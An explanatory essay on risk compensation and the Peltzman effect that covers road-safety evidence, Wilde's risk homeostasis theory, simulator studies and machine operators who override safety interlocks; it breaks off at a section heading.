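# Risk Compensation and Operators Who Defeat Safety Devices

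## What risk compensation is and how a safety margin can be lost

Risk compensation means that people tend to take more risk when they feel better protected. The idea comes mainly from road safety, where researchers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether better brakes and stronger cars save as many lives as engineers expect. Risk compensation can reduce a safety margin, the distance a designer leaves between expected conditions and the point of failure or injury. In a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in 2000, James Hedlund described people who "use up" added safety through riskier actions. People can also disable the device that provides the margin, which is a different problem with different remedies.

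A driver can use up the protection a seat belt gives by driving faster. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson describes driving at 65 to 70 mph in the early 1990s with his wife and their daughter, who was about seven. The girl wanted a book from a suitcase in the back and could reach it only by undoing her seat belt. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed to 55 mph and watched the road more carefully than usual. He was therefore content to drive 10 to 15 mph faster when her belt was fastened. Nothing was wrong with the belt, but he took its protection into account when he chose a speed.

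A machine operator in South Kirkby, England, lost her protection another way, by overriding a safety device. In March 2024 she was cleaning a logo-printing machine at a firm that makes wooden cable drums. The machine had a guard over its rollers and an interlock, a device that prevents a machine from running, or a door from opening, while a hazard is present. She raised the guard, overrode the interlock so that the rollers would turn, and wiped them with a paper towel. The rollers drew in her fingers and partly severed two of them. The case comes from *Manufacturer fined after employee's fingers severed* (2026), a notice by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE inspectors found that the interlock was easy to override and that the company had neither maintained the machine adequately nor trained her properly to use it.

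Henderson compensated, whereas the operator defeated a safety device, which means making it ineffective so that work can go on without it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) call this bypassing in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, and give bridging or removing the device as examples. A driver who compensates still has the belt on in a crash, so the engineer's figure for the protection it gives can remain correct even if the number of crashes goes up. An operator who overrides an interlock loses its protection for as long as the override lasts.

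The motives can differ too. Compensation starts from a feeling of safety, but an operator who feels no safer may still defeat a guard because the job is hard to do with it in place. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) reports in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* that the safeguards people defeat are usually ones that slow a task down or prevent them from finishing it.

### Four terms and how much each one claims

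Behavioural adaptation, the broadest term, means any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure and that the measure's designers did not intend, whether it increases or reduces risk. A driver who fastens a belt, thinks about crashing and slows down has adapted, and so has one who speeds up. Pfafferott explains in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that an OECD expert group chose the word "adaptation" because it was neutral. The group accepted that people respond to safety measures but did not want to commit itself to a theory of why.

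Risk compensation covers only the changes in behaviour that add risk, and it can be small. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) measured it during the Covid-19 pandemic. In more than 4,500 encounters in Paris, testers with or without a surgical mask stopped pedestrians from one metre away and asked for directions. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 cm closer to a masked tester. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance shrank more, by 12 to 18%. The researchers then put their results into a model of contagion. Even when they assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people come 15 cm closer to its wearer, the lost distance never cancelled the mask's protection.

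The Peltzman effect is the loss of some or all of a safety rule's expected benefit through risk compensation. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study found that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. The theory doesn't require the whole benefit to disappear, though many people take the term to mean that. In his piece for Econlib, Henderson compares the effect to the law of demand. People buy more of a good when it gets cheaper, but not necessarily so much more that their total spending rises. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says his remaining dispute with his critics is about how large the response is in particular cases.

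Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk, which the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) defines as the level people "accept, tolerate, prefer, desire or choose". On this view, if a safer car makes drivers feel less risk than their target, they drive less carefully until the risk they feel returns to it, so protection alone brings no lasting gain. Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006) notes that Wilde's theory predicts people will give up practically all of the benefit, while Peltzman's does not predict how much they will give up.

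Risk compensation and risk homeostasis need different evidence. One experiment in which protected people behave a little less carefully is enough to establish risk compensation, but it provides almost no support for risk homeostasis. A measure that kept saving lives for decades, with no change in how much risk people wanted, would be strong evidence against homeostasis. The mask study shows why the two claims need separating. People who thought the mask made infection less likely did come closer to others, as Wilde's mechanism predicts, but most of the mask's protection could remain.

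### Why a driver differs from a beam

Structural engineers give a beam a safety factor, the ratio between the load at which it would fail and the load they expect it to carry. If they make the beam stronger, the load stays the same and the margin grows by the amount they calculated. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) gives the similar examples of limiting the load on an electrical grid to prevent fires and building houses to withstand earthquakes. A material property no longer leads directly to an outcome when the outcome also depends on someone's choices. People handle a kitchen knife differently when they know it is very sharp, and they walk differently on a trail that looks steep and slippery.

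A driver or operator is an adaptive component of the system, one that changes its behaviour to serve its own ends when the design changes. Gibson and Crooks pointed out in 1938 that better brakes shorten the distance a car needs to stop, but the driver soon learns the new distance and allows only the same relative margin as before. Smeed agreed in 1949 that people would nearly always tend to adapt in this way, but he saw no reason why this should always bring accidents back to exactly their old number.

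Measurements of actual driving support Smeed. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) describes an experiment that Evans and Herman ran on two private roads that crossed. A driver waited in a stationary car while another car approached at constant speed, and the experimenters recorded the last moment at which the driver would still pull across. The same people drove the waiting car with its acceleration set to normal and to sluggish. The normal setting gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they used up about three quarters of the extra margin and kept the rest. Similarly, Rumar and colleagues found that drivers with studded tyres took a Swedish bend faster than drivers without them, but still kept some of the benefit of the better grip.

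Some safety features in cars do work almost like the structural beam. Evans's example is the steel side-guard beams inside the doors. Most drivers don't know the beams are there, so they can hardly drive differently because of them.

### How much behaviour has to change

Suppose a device cuts the harm in each crash by a fraction *e*, and that the people who have it respond by crashing more often, by a fraction *k*. The user's risk is then the old risk multiplied by

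(1 + *k*)(1 − *e*).

If nobody changes behaviour, *k* is zero and risk falls by *e*, which is the engineering estimate. If *k* is above zero, the actual reduction is *e* − *k*(1 − *e*). The gain disappears when the product equals 1, which happens at *k* = *e*/(1 − *e*). The offset, the share of the engineering estimate lost because behaviour changed, is *k*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

Take a device that cuts harm per crash by 45%. Crashes would have to rise by 82% to cancel it. If they rise by 10%, the user's risk is 1.10 × 0.55 = 0.605 of what it was, a fall of 39.5% where the engineer promised 45%. The offset is about 12%. The same 10% rise does far more damage to a weak device:

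| Harm per crash cut by | Rise in crashes that cancels the gain | Fall in user's risk if crashes rise 10% | Offset if crashes rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 17.5% | 30% |
| 45% | 82% | 39.5% | 12% |
| 90% | 900% | 89% | 1% |

This table is useful for judging a safety measure even before looking at any study of behaviour. If a device prevents a tenth of the harm, a barely noticeable change in driving is enough to cancel the benefit. If it prevents nine tenths, users would have to crash ten times as often to cancel it. Risk homeostasis implies that they eventually would, or that they would raise their risk to the same extent in some other way, so the theory can require a very large change in behaviour.

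The formula treats the extra crashes as no more severe than the old ones, but a driver who compensates by speeding will also hit things harder. The device then cuts harm per crash by less than *e*, so a smaller rise in crashes cancels the benefit.

Evans writes the same relation as actual change = (1 + *f*) × engineering change, where *f* is the response of users. An offset of 12% is *f* = −0.12, and a complete loss is *f* = −1. If *f* is positive, people have become more careful and the measure works better than the engineer expected. If *f* is below −1, the measure does harm. His main example of harm is a five-year comparison by Herms of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer, although drivers did nothing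 to make them safer. That may be right, but a city might also paint its crossings where the traffic is already worst.

The calculations so far cover only the person with the device. A driver's seat belt or airbag does not protect pedestrians, so if crashes rise by 10%, a pedestrian's risk rises by up to 10%, depending on how many of the extra crashes involve people on foot. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* makes the same point about other vehicles and cyclists, noting that when a driver gives up some personal safety to save time, everyone nearby bears part of the added risk.

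This changes the total number of deaths as well as their distribution. In a country with 100 road deaths, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, fitting every car with the 45% device would cut deaths to 64 if driving did not change. If crashes of every kind rose by 10%, deaths would fall only to about 70, including 22 pedestrians. The extra crashes would offset 18% of the expected reduction in deaths for the whole country, compared with 12% for car occupants alone. A 56% rise in crashes would bring total deaths back to 100, while it would take an 82% rise to bring occupant deaths back to 80.

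The effect of defeating a device is calculated differently. Suppose a guard prevents 95% of injuries, and operators defeat it for a tenth of their exposure to the hazard. Of every 100 potential injuries, 90 fall in the exposure where the guard works, and 4.5 of these still occur. The other 10 all occur, which makes 14.5 in total, compared with the 5 that the designer calculated. The guard loses only about a tenth of its benefit, but there are nearly three times as many injuries as expected. Defeating a device even occasionally adds the most injuries when the device is very effective, although compensation hardly affects such devices.

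### When the lost margin is worth something

An offset can be reasonable. At the UCLA workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, Henderson argued that being able to drive more "intensely" is itself a benefit because it saves time. At 65 mph, 100 miles takes about 17 minutes less than at 55. Henderson recalls in his Econlib piece that Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its goal of fewer deaths, not adding up costs and benefits. Vrolix likewise calls offsetting behaviour "not irrational", because protection makes each extra bit of speed less dangerous and so the driver goes faster.

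Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz model this. A person chooses how much risk of harm to accept. Accepting more risk improves the chance of some advantage, such as arriving early, but each further increase in risk improves it by less. A rational person stops when the added advantage is no longer worth the added risk. A safer environment moves that stopping point, and someone who adjusts their behavior to match ends up better off by their own standards, even if injury figures improve less than the regulator hoped.

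That defence works only if people judge the risk correctly. In the second half of the model, they underestimate it and so take more risk than they intended. The paper even argues that a regulator can sometimes help such people by making conditions worse, because they misjudge some levels of risk less badly than others.

It also works only for people who bear the risk they choose. When a driver goes faster, pedestrians face more risk but don't arrive any earlier. Factory workers can also be put at risk by someone else's choice. DGUV distinguishes defeating a safeguard for one task and then restoring it from defeating it permanently, and warns that a permanent defeat endangers people who do not know about it. When an operator defeats a guard to keep production moving, the operator risks injured fingers while the employer gets much of the gain.

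### What a person judging a measure needs to ask

Crash records do not answer these questions by themselves. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that a driver with airbags may drive more aggressively than one without, so comparing their injuries after a crash mixes up what the airbag did with what the driver did. To separate them, someone judging a measure has to work through roughly these questions:

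1. Will people notice the measure, and do they have anything to gain by using up the protection?
2. Have deaths or injuries fallen by less than the engineering estimate, and how reliable is the estimate of what would have happened otherwise?
3. Could selective recruitment explain the shortfall? If careful people adopt a measure first, its apparent benefit shrinks although nobody has changed their behaviour.
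4. Did chance decide who got the device in any of the studies, and did the kinds of crash that compensation should affect become more common?
5. Has anyone watched the same people with and without the protection?
6. If the device takes over part of the task, does the person keep doing the rest?
7. How often do operators defeat the device, and what injuries have followed?
8. Can a designer take away the reason for defeating it?
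9. Does experience with drivers and operators carry over to AI systems, which some people also describe as components with ends of their own?

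## Predicting whether people will respond to a safety measure

There are no crash figures for a safety measure before it is installed, so predicting how people will respond requires a theory of what drivers and operators are trying to achieve. Researchers have proposed several, nearly all about driving. They agree that people adapt to some measures, but disagree about what people are trying to maintain, and therefore about how much protection remains after they adapt.

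### What drivers may be trying to do

Gibson and Crooks thought that a driver sees a "field of safe travel" ahead, meaning all the paths the car could take without hitting anything, and tries to stay in the middle of it. When their brakes improve, drivers keep the same relative margin, which is the ratio between this field and the stopping distance. Suppose a driver who needs 40 metres to stop likes to have 80 metres clear. With brakes that stop the car in 30 metres, the same driver will be content with 60.

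Gibson and Crooks's 1938 remark that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer is more cautious than most quotations suggest. Later reviews, including Vrolix's, start the quotation at "More efficient brakes", but Jackson's *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (1991) quotes the whole sentence, which begins "Except for emergencies". In an emergency a driver brakes as hard as the car allows, so better brakes still prevent some crashes. Gibson and Crooks therefore predicted that only part of the safety benefit would be lost, as Smeed did in 1949.

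Economists expect drivers to trade some of the added safety for speed, and usually to end up safer than before. How much they trade depends on personal taste. They can also trade safety for other things. Vrolix cites an extension by Orr that includes letting small children stand in the front seat, allowing teenagers to drive, and driving while tired or drunk. Measuring only speed would miss these behaviors.

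The Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala proposed in the 1970s that drivers feel no risk most of the time. In their zero-risk model, drivers keep familiar margins of time and distance out of habit and become afraid only when a margin gets too small. Being in a hurry or wanting to show off can push drivers towards smaller margins. Under this model, a safety measure loses its benefit if it lets drivers go faster before they feel uneasy, but drivers are not trying to restore a preferred level of risk.

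In 2005, Fuller proposed that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving, rather than its risk, at a level they like, mainly by changing speed. Wider lanes or better lighting would then make people drive faster even if they felt no safer, because driving had become easier. A device that works only during a crash would not affect how they drive, because it leaves the difficulty of driving unchanged.

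### Wilde's feedback loop

Wilde's claim that people return to their target risk depends on a feedback loop. As he describes it in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), the loop works like this:

1. People have a target level of risk. It depends on the expected gains and costs of risky behaviour and on the expected gains and costs of safe behaviour.
2. As they drive, they perceive some level of risk.
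3. They compare the perceived level with the target.
4. If they feel safer than they need to, they drive faster or less attentively. If they feel less safe, they take more care.
5. Everyone's actions over a year or so add up to the accident rate of the whole country or region.
6. After a delay, people become aware of that rate. It changes the risk they perceive, and the loop continues from step 2.

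Wilde compares people's target level of risk to the setting on a thermostat. An insensitive thermometer or a slow boiler makes the temperature of a house swing up and down, but the average stays at whatever the owner set, and only a new setting can change it permanently. He allows one exception, that people may consistently misjudge risk, just as a thermometer can always read too high. As an example of a useless improvement, he says that if cigarettes were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many.

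Jackson gives the theory as an equation, *A* = *R* × *H* × *N*, in which *A* is the total accident loss, *R* the average target risk, *H* the average hours of exposure and *N* the number of people. The equation includes neither the condition of the cars and roads nor the distance travelled. If people spend the same hours on the road but cover twice as many kilometres, deaths per kilometre can halve while deaths per hour stay the same. Wilde can therefore accept that travel has become far safer per kilometre without contradicting the theory.

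In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor note that drivers can also return to their target level of risk by switching to another form of transport or by not travelling at all. A motorcyclist might take the train in bad weather, for example. An experiment that observes people only while they drive would miss both responses.

### Objections, and Wilde's replies

The most obvious objection is that roads have become safer per person as well as per kilometre. Wilde pointed to American figures from 1927 to 1987, in which deaths per head showed no clear trend while deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth. His critics start from 1966 instead. American deaths per head fell by 26% between then and 1987, and by another 18% over roughly the next decade.

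Wilde argues that the level of risk people accept can change, and he thinks it falls in bad economic times. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports no downward trend in road deaths per head once high unemployment is taken into account. Wilde's *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* links yearly changes in road deaths per head to the economy in seven countries. The link may well be real, but a recession can also take lorries, commuters and young drivers off the road, which would reduce deaths without any change in the risk that people accept.

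Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the target level of risk separately from the accident rate. Vrolix reports Elvik's criticism that Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target or say how to measure it. Without a measurement, people can always attribute a lasting fall in deaths to a fall in the target.

The feedback in step 6 is also hard to believe. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room it controls, but few drivers know their country's accident rate. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans doubts that fatality figures or news reports could change the effect of something like a hidden door beam by more than a "microscopic amount". Wilde says the feedback may take time but not how much, so a supporter can call almost any improvement temporary. Hoyes and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, admit that it allows any result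 in the short term.

Wilde predicts that rewarding people for avoiding accidents will work where engineering fails. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention, in which incentives and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements. This is useful to an employer, but an economist without Wilde's theory would also expect people to take more care when paid to. The ILO Encyclopaedia also notes that workers under such schemes may fail to report minor accidents.

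### Sweden changes sides

Supporters of homeostasis often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Many people expected heavy casualties. According to Popular Science, the country reported 157 accidents that day, far fewer than usual, and only a few were serious. Road deaths fell 18%, from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, although the first eight months of 1967 came before the switch.

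The improvement then disappeared. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* describes an initial 40% drop in motor insurance claims. It says in one place that accidents returned to their previous level over six weeks, and in another that they had done so by 1969. Vrolix says the return took one year. John Adams, a geographer who shares much of Wilde's view, attributed the temporary improvement to a "national false sense of insecurity" in a talk covered by Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987). He argued that people had heard so many warnings that they drove with great care until they found out that the roads were not so dangerous.

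Adams is probably right about the fear, though Sweden also lowered its speed limits around the switch, which explains some of the early fall in accidents. But Sweden is a poor test of Wilde's theory of homeostasis, because a test needs a lasting change in the actual danger, and driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once people are used to it. Even if drivers never compensated for anything, we would expect accidents to return to normal after the speed limits went back up and the novelty wore off.

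Small cars come closer to this, since they protect their occupants less for as long as they are on the road. Evans reports that a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as one in a crash between two large cars. Yet relative to the number of cars registered, and after correcting for drivers' ages, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries than crashes between large cars. Taken at face value, these figures mean that drivers more than offset the extra danger, whereas homeostasis requires only that they offset it. However, small cars may also be driven fewer kilometres, on slower roads and by more cautious owners, and correcting for age would not remove those differences.

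### Tests in driving simulators

A simulator lets researchers change the danger and keep everything else the same. Hoyes and colleagues had 70 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60, drive behind slower cars on a simulated road with oncoming traffic. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 mph in one session and 30 to 40 mph in the other. Passing a faster car takes longer, so the session with faster cars left less room for error.

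In that supposedly riskier session, people pulled out less often with an oncoming car in view, and they hit fewer other vehicles. They adjusted within about ten minutes. Hoyes and colleagues call this the clearest support so far for Wilde's theory, but homeostasis predicts that collisions will stay the same, and here they fell. Other behaviour also contradicted the theory, as people drove faster and closer to the car in front. There is also less reason to overtake a faster car. The researchers reply that two people in a pilot run thought the faster traffic more hazardous, but this is weak evidence for an assumption the whole experiment depends on.

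Jackson's experiment, a master's thesis supervised by Roger Blackman, is a better test because it changed two things that should have different effects under Wilde's theory: the speed limit and the penalty for accidents. Thirteen men and eleven women each drove four ten-minute sessions. The speed limit was high in some sessions and low in others, and drivers paid a fine for breaking it. They also lost either 50 cents or two dollars for each accident. The larger accident penalty should lower drivers' target level of risk and so reduce the number of crashes, but a lower speed limit should not, because drivers would take their risks in some other way.

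The results matched both predictions. The effect of accident costs does little to separate the theories, since any theory in which people make sensible trade-offs predicts it. The speed limit result is more interesting, but the study found no clear difference among 24 people, and a study of that size could easily miss a moderate one. Losing two dollars is also not much like being injured. Hoyes and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier simulator studies that used points in place of physical risk.

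Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers’ speed?*, looked for the quantity that drivers hold constant. They started from three older experiments:

- Taylor measured the skin's electrical response, a sign of tension, in 12 people who each drove 100 km near London. Its average level had almost no correlation with speed across 40 stretches of road (*r* = −0.04). Wilde took this as important support for constant risk. Taylor himself admitted that the response might be constant because it had nothing to do with risk.
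- Fuller and colleagues showed 40 people videos of roads at various speeds. The faster the video, the harder people thought it would be to drive there.
- Van Winsum and Godthelp measured time-to-line-crossing, the time before a car would leave its lane if the driver held the wheel still. Between the tightest and the widest curves speed rose by 60%, but this margin rose by only 14%.

Each of these experiments tested only one of two predictions. If drivers choose their speed to keep something constant, that quantity should stay level when they are free to slow down and change when they are not. The Delft researchers tested both predictions on the same 24 people in a simulator. Participants drove a car 1.8 metres wide between rows of cones, in lanes from 3.6 to 2.0 metres wide. They drove once at a speed they chose, once at a fixed 90 km/h and once at a fixed 130 km/h.

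People drove faster in wider lanes, as expected, but none of the three candidates passed both tests. Skin response was not sensitive enough to lane width when the speed was fixed. Reported effort and time-to-line-crossing did not stay constant when drivers could choose their speed. The rate at which drivers reversed their steering performed best, though none of the three theories is built on it. The experiment was a weak test of fear, because hitting a cone produced only a red dot and a loud tone. Still, it shows that detecting adaptation is much easier than identifying what people are keeping constant.

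Drivers also adapt in this way on real roads, by varying amounts. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites speeds 3.2 km/h higher for every extra 30 cm of lane width in New South Wales, but only about 1.7 km/h lower for every 30 cm removed in Ontario. It also describes a Finnish study that compared 548 km of randomly chosen road fitted with reflector posts with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre. A single measure with no visible benefit fits homeostasis, but it also fits Fuller's account and the economic one, under which a measure can lose all its benefit but need not.

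### Compensation without homeostasis

The mask study by Aranguren and colleagues separates the two ideas more clearly than the driving experiments do, because it measured both the distance people kept and how likely they thought they were to be infected. In virtual reality, the mask cut the perceived chance of infection by 36 to 51%. People whose perceived risk fell most also reduced their distance most, by 16 to 26%, while those who thought the mask made no difference showed no reliable change in distance.

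So perceived risk does seem to drive the response, and Aranguren and colleagues treat this as evidence for homeostasis as a psychological mechanism. But this doesn't show that people restore the old level of risk. Participants rated the danger at distances they had chosen themselves, and they apparently still felt much safer with the mask. If they had been returning to a target level of risk, moving closer should have removed that feeling.

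### Hedlund's four conditions

Psychologists still disagree about risk compensation, but someone assessing a new device can use four conditions from Hedlund's 2000 lecture, which Vrolix sets out as rules of thumb. People are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the measure, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no reason to change their behavior, or if someone tightly controls what they do. A measure can affect people by changing the task itself or how safe they feel.

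The table applies these conditions to three devices. A collapsible steering column folds up in a frontal crash instead of being pushed into the driver's chest.

| | Collapsible steering column | Better brakes | Machine guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice it? | Rarely | Yes, whenever they brake | Yes, whenever they need to reach past it |
| Does it affect them? | Not until they crash | Yes, the car stops sooner | Yes, it can slow the job |
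| Do they have a reason to change? | Very little | Yes, they can save time | Yes, they can save time or effort |
| Are they free to change? | Yes | Largely | Depends on supervision and on how easy the guard is to override |
| Likely response | Almost none | Partial compensation | Defeating the guard |

Observations of braking agree with the middle column. Evans describes a study of two junctions with traffic lights, where drivers of newer cars braked harder when they stopped but were also more likely to enter the junction after the light had turned red. Owners of newer cars may differ in other ways, so brakes may not fully explain the difference. Munich taxi drivers randomly assigned cars with antilock brakes had no fewer crashes overall than drivers without them.

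Elvik adds predictions that Vrolix also lists. People should respond more to measures that prevent crashes than to measures that reduce injuries, partly because a driver feels the effect of better brakes every day. He also expects people to respond more when a measure has a larger engineering effect. But a larger effect is also harder to cancel, so a powerful and conspicuous device may still keep most of its benefit.

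The checklist can mislead because people may respond to a safety measure even if they don't notice it. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) found more risk-taking in people who were not explicitly aware of wearing protection. Similarly, car buyers who have never heard of a collapsible steering column may drive less carefully because they have heard that new cars are safer.

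People can respond to a safety measure for reasons unrelated to feeling safe, so a designer who asks only whether it will make them feel protected can fail to predict the response. Israel made green traffic lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Evans reports that crashes went up. Some drivers apparently used the warning to try to get across in time, and others decided to go and then had to stop, which led to rear-end collisions.

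Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers adapt only if they have both a motive and some way to act on it. The freedom to adapt can change. An operator with a spanner can take off a fixed machine guard, and then has complete freedom and no protection. While the guard is in place, the operator has little room to be careless around the moving parts, so the fourth condition appears to rule out compensation. An assessor should therefore ask separately whether people can work less carefully behind the guard and whether they can remove it.

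The four answers also don't predict how large the response will be. In Evans and Herman's experiment with faster and slower acceleration, all four pointed towards compensation, yet the drivers kept part of the extra margin. The answers would be the same for reflector posts on the Finnish roads, where no visible benefit remained.

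## Estimating the offset from national deaths: Peltzman's study of car safety rules

Once a safety measure has been in force for a few years, researchers can look in the death figures for how people responded, instead of predicting it. But nobody can count the people who would have died without the measure, so researchers have to estimate that number. Sam Peltzman did so for American cars in 1975, and economists argued about his estimate for decades.

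In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in every new car. Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, a collapsible steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. The brakes could help prevent a crash, while the other items only protect people during one. Drivers did not have to wear the belts until states later passed separate laws.

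The engineering estimates were large. Peltzman's abstract, which LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* quotes, gives them as 20% more road deaths a year without the devices, which is equivalent to a cut of about 17% with them (from 120 to 100). The Cato Institute reports that supporters of seat-belt standards expected the death rate for vehicle occupants alone to fall by 10 to 25% by 1972.

### Comparing actual deaths with a projection

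Peltzman's main analysis had three steps:

1. He took the American death rate for each year from 1947 to 1965, before the federal rules, and fitted an equation that related it to income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young people in the population, the cost of having an accident and a time trend.
2. He put the figures for 1966 to 1972 into the same equation. This gave a projected death rate for each of those years, as if the rules had never existed.
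3. He compared the projection with the deaths that actually occurred.

If the engineers were right and nobody drove differently, deaths should have been well below the projection, but Peltzman found that they were not. The result he was most confident about, as reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman was less sure of the reason. The yearly figures suggested that the rules had saved some occupants, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His comparison of states did not show the same pattern. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a version for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is much weaker than the claim usually attributed to him. He told Chicago Booth Review in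 2016 that they investigated and found a change in behaviour only after his research assistant had failed to find any benefit from the rules.

Besides the response of drivers, Peltzman's abstract mentions another possible reason for the missing benefit, "nonregulatory demand for safety", meaning that people would have bought some safety equipment without a federal rule. Some states had also already required seat belts. Part of the improvement before 1966 may therefore have come from safer cars, and a projection from those years assumes that this improvement would have continued. The federal rules could then add little even if every device worked perfectly and everyone drove as before. Peltzman returned to this theme in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), where he argues that unregulated progress often brings the benefits regulators intended, but more slowly and quietly.

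A rule can have no effect on deaths even when there is no risk compensation. To show compensation, Peltzman also needed evidence of the extra crashes and extra pedestrian deaths.

Using speed in the equation causes a different problem. If belts made people drive faster, the higher speeds after 1965 are part of the response Peltzman wanted to measure. But the equation treats them as if they would have happened anyway, which makes the projected death rate too high and the rules look more effective than they were. This error would make an offset look smaller, so it can't explain why he found one. Keeler's later study, *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), avoided the problem by using speed limits instead of observed speeds.

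### What "driving intensity" predicts

Peltzman compared driving to the choice between leisure and income. Drivers want what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills, but they can have more of it only by accepting a higher chance of being killed. A safer car reduces the extra risk of death that comes with more intensity, so they choose more of it.

LibreTexts turns this into a small model. If *r* is the driver's risk, *I* is driving intensity and *S* is how safe the car is, then

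*I* = *S* × *r*.

The driver's satisfaction is (1 − *r*) × *I*, which goes up with intensity and down with risk. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *S* × *r*(1 − *r*). This is greatest when *r* is 50%, whatever the value of *S*. (The textbook uses absurdly high risks so that its graphs are readable.)

Now suppose a new car is twice as safe. An engineer who assumes that intensity stays at 0.5 expects the risk to fall from 50% to 25%. But in the model the driver doubles the intensity to 1.0, so the risk stays at 50% and the offset is complete.

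This looks like a proof of Peltzman's result, but it depends entirely on the formula for satisfaction. Suppose driving is worth nothing to someone until its intensity reaches 0.2, perhaps because a very slow trip is useless. Satisfaction is then (1 − *r*)(*I* − 0.2), and the driver keeps a little of the added safety. If we add 0.2 instead of subtracting it, the safer car leads the driver to choose a higher risk than before:

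| Driver's satisfaction | Risk in the old car | Risk in the safer car at the old intensity | Risk the driver actually chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − *r*)(*I* − 0.2) | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| (1 − *r*) × *I* | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| (1 − *r*)(*I* + 0.2) | 40% | 20% | 45% |

All three drivers are rational, and all three drive more intensively in the safer car. This cancels 83% of the safety gain engineers estimated for the first driver and all of it for the second, and it leaves the third less safe than before. LibreTexts also concludes that theory can't determine the size of the offset.

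If safety equipment leads drivers to crash more often, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, because the equipment protects only people inside the car. The theory's prediction about total deaths is less definite, so deaths of pedestrians and cyclists test it better, and several of Peltzman's critics concentrated on them.

### Objections to the data and the equation

H. C. Joksch tried to rebuild Peltzman's equations and reported that they were unstable, which he thought made them useless for prediction (Joksch and Peltzman 1976, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*). He also found some of the variables arbitrary and some correlated with each other, and said that Peltzman had left out important factors. The equation's results for young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents.

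Correlated variables matter more here than in many studies because Peltzman had only 19 yearly death rates from which to estimate the effects of six variables. Incomes rose through most of those years, so an equation that explains the falling death rate by rising income can fit almost as well as one that explains it by the passing of time. The two equations give similar projections as long as income keeps rising at the same pace. If income growth speeds up or slows down after 1965, the projections differ, and the earlier data provide little help in choosing between them.

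Joksch also pointed out that Peltzman's comparison of states disagreed with his yearly figures on important factors. Peltzman had acknowledged in his abstract that the two differed on who was dying. Extra pedestrian deaths were his main evidence of compensation, so a second dataset that did not show them should have counted heavily against that part of his argument.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticized how Peltzman had grouped the deaths. The theory, as Robertson describes it, predicts more injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But motorcycling was growing quickly in the United States during the 1960s, which would increase motorcyclist deaths even if car drivers behaved as before. State helmet laws reduced those deaths. A combined death rate for everyone outside a car mixes these changes with any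 effect of the car rules.

When Robertson changed the model to allow for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved, and removed the variables he thought distorted it, the results suggested that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths. This is the most damaging of the early objections because it offers a specific explanation for the pattern that Peltzman had attributed to riskier driving. Still, Robertson chose which variables to remove, and someone who chose differently could get a different answer from the same records.

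Peltzman published replies to both critics. He later remarked that only the size of the response is in dispute, but Robertson wrote that there was no evidence of riskier driving in regulated vehicles.

### How a small error in the trend becomes a full offset

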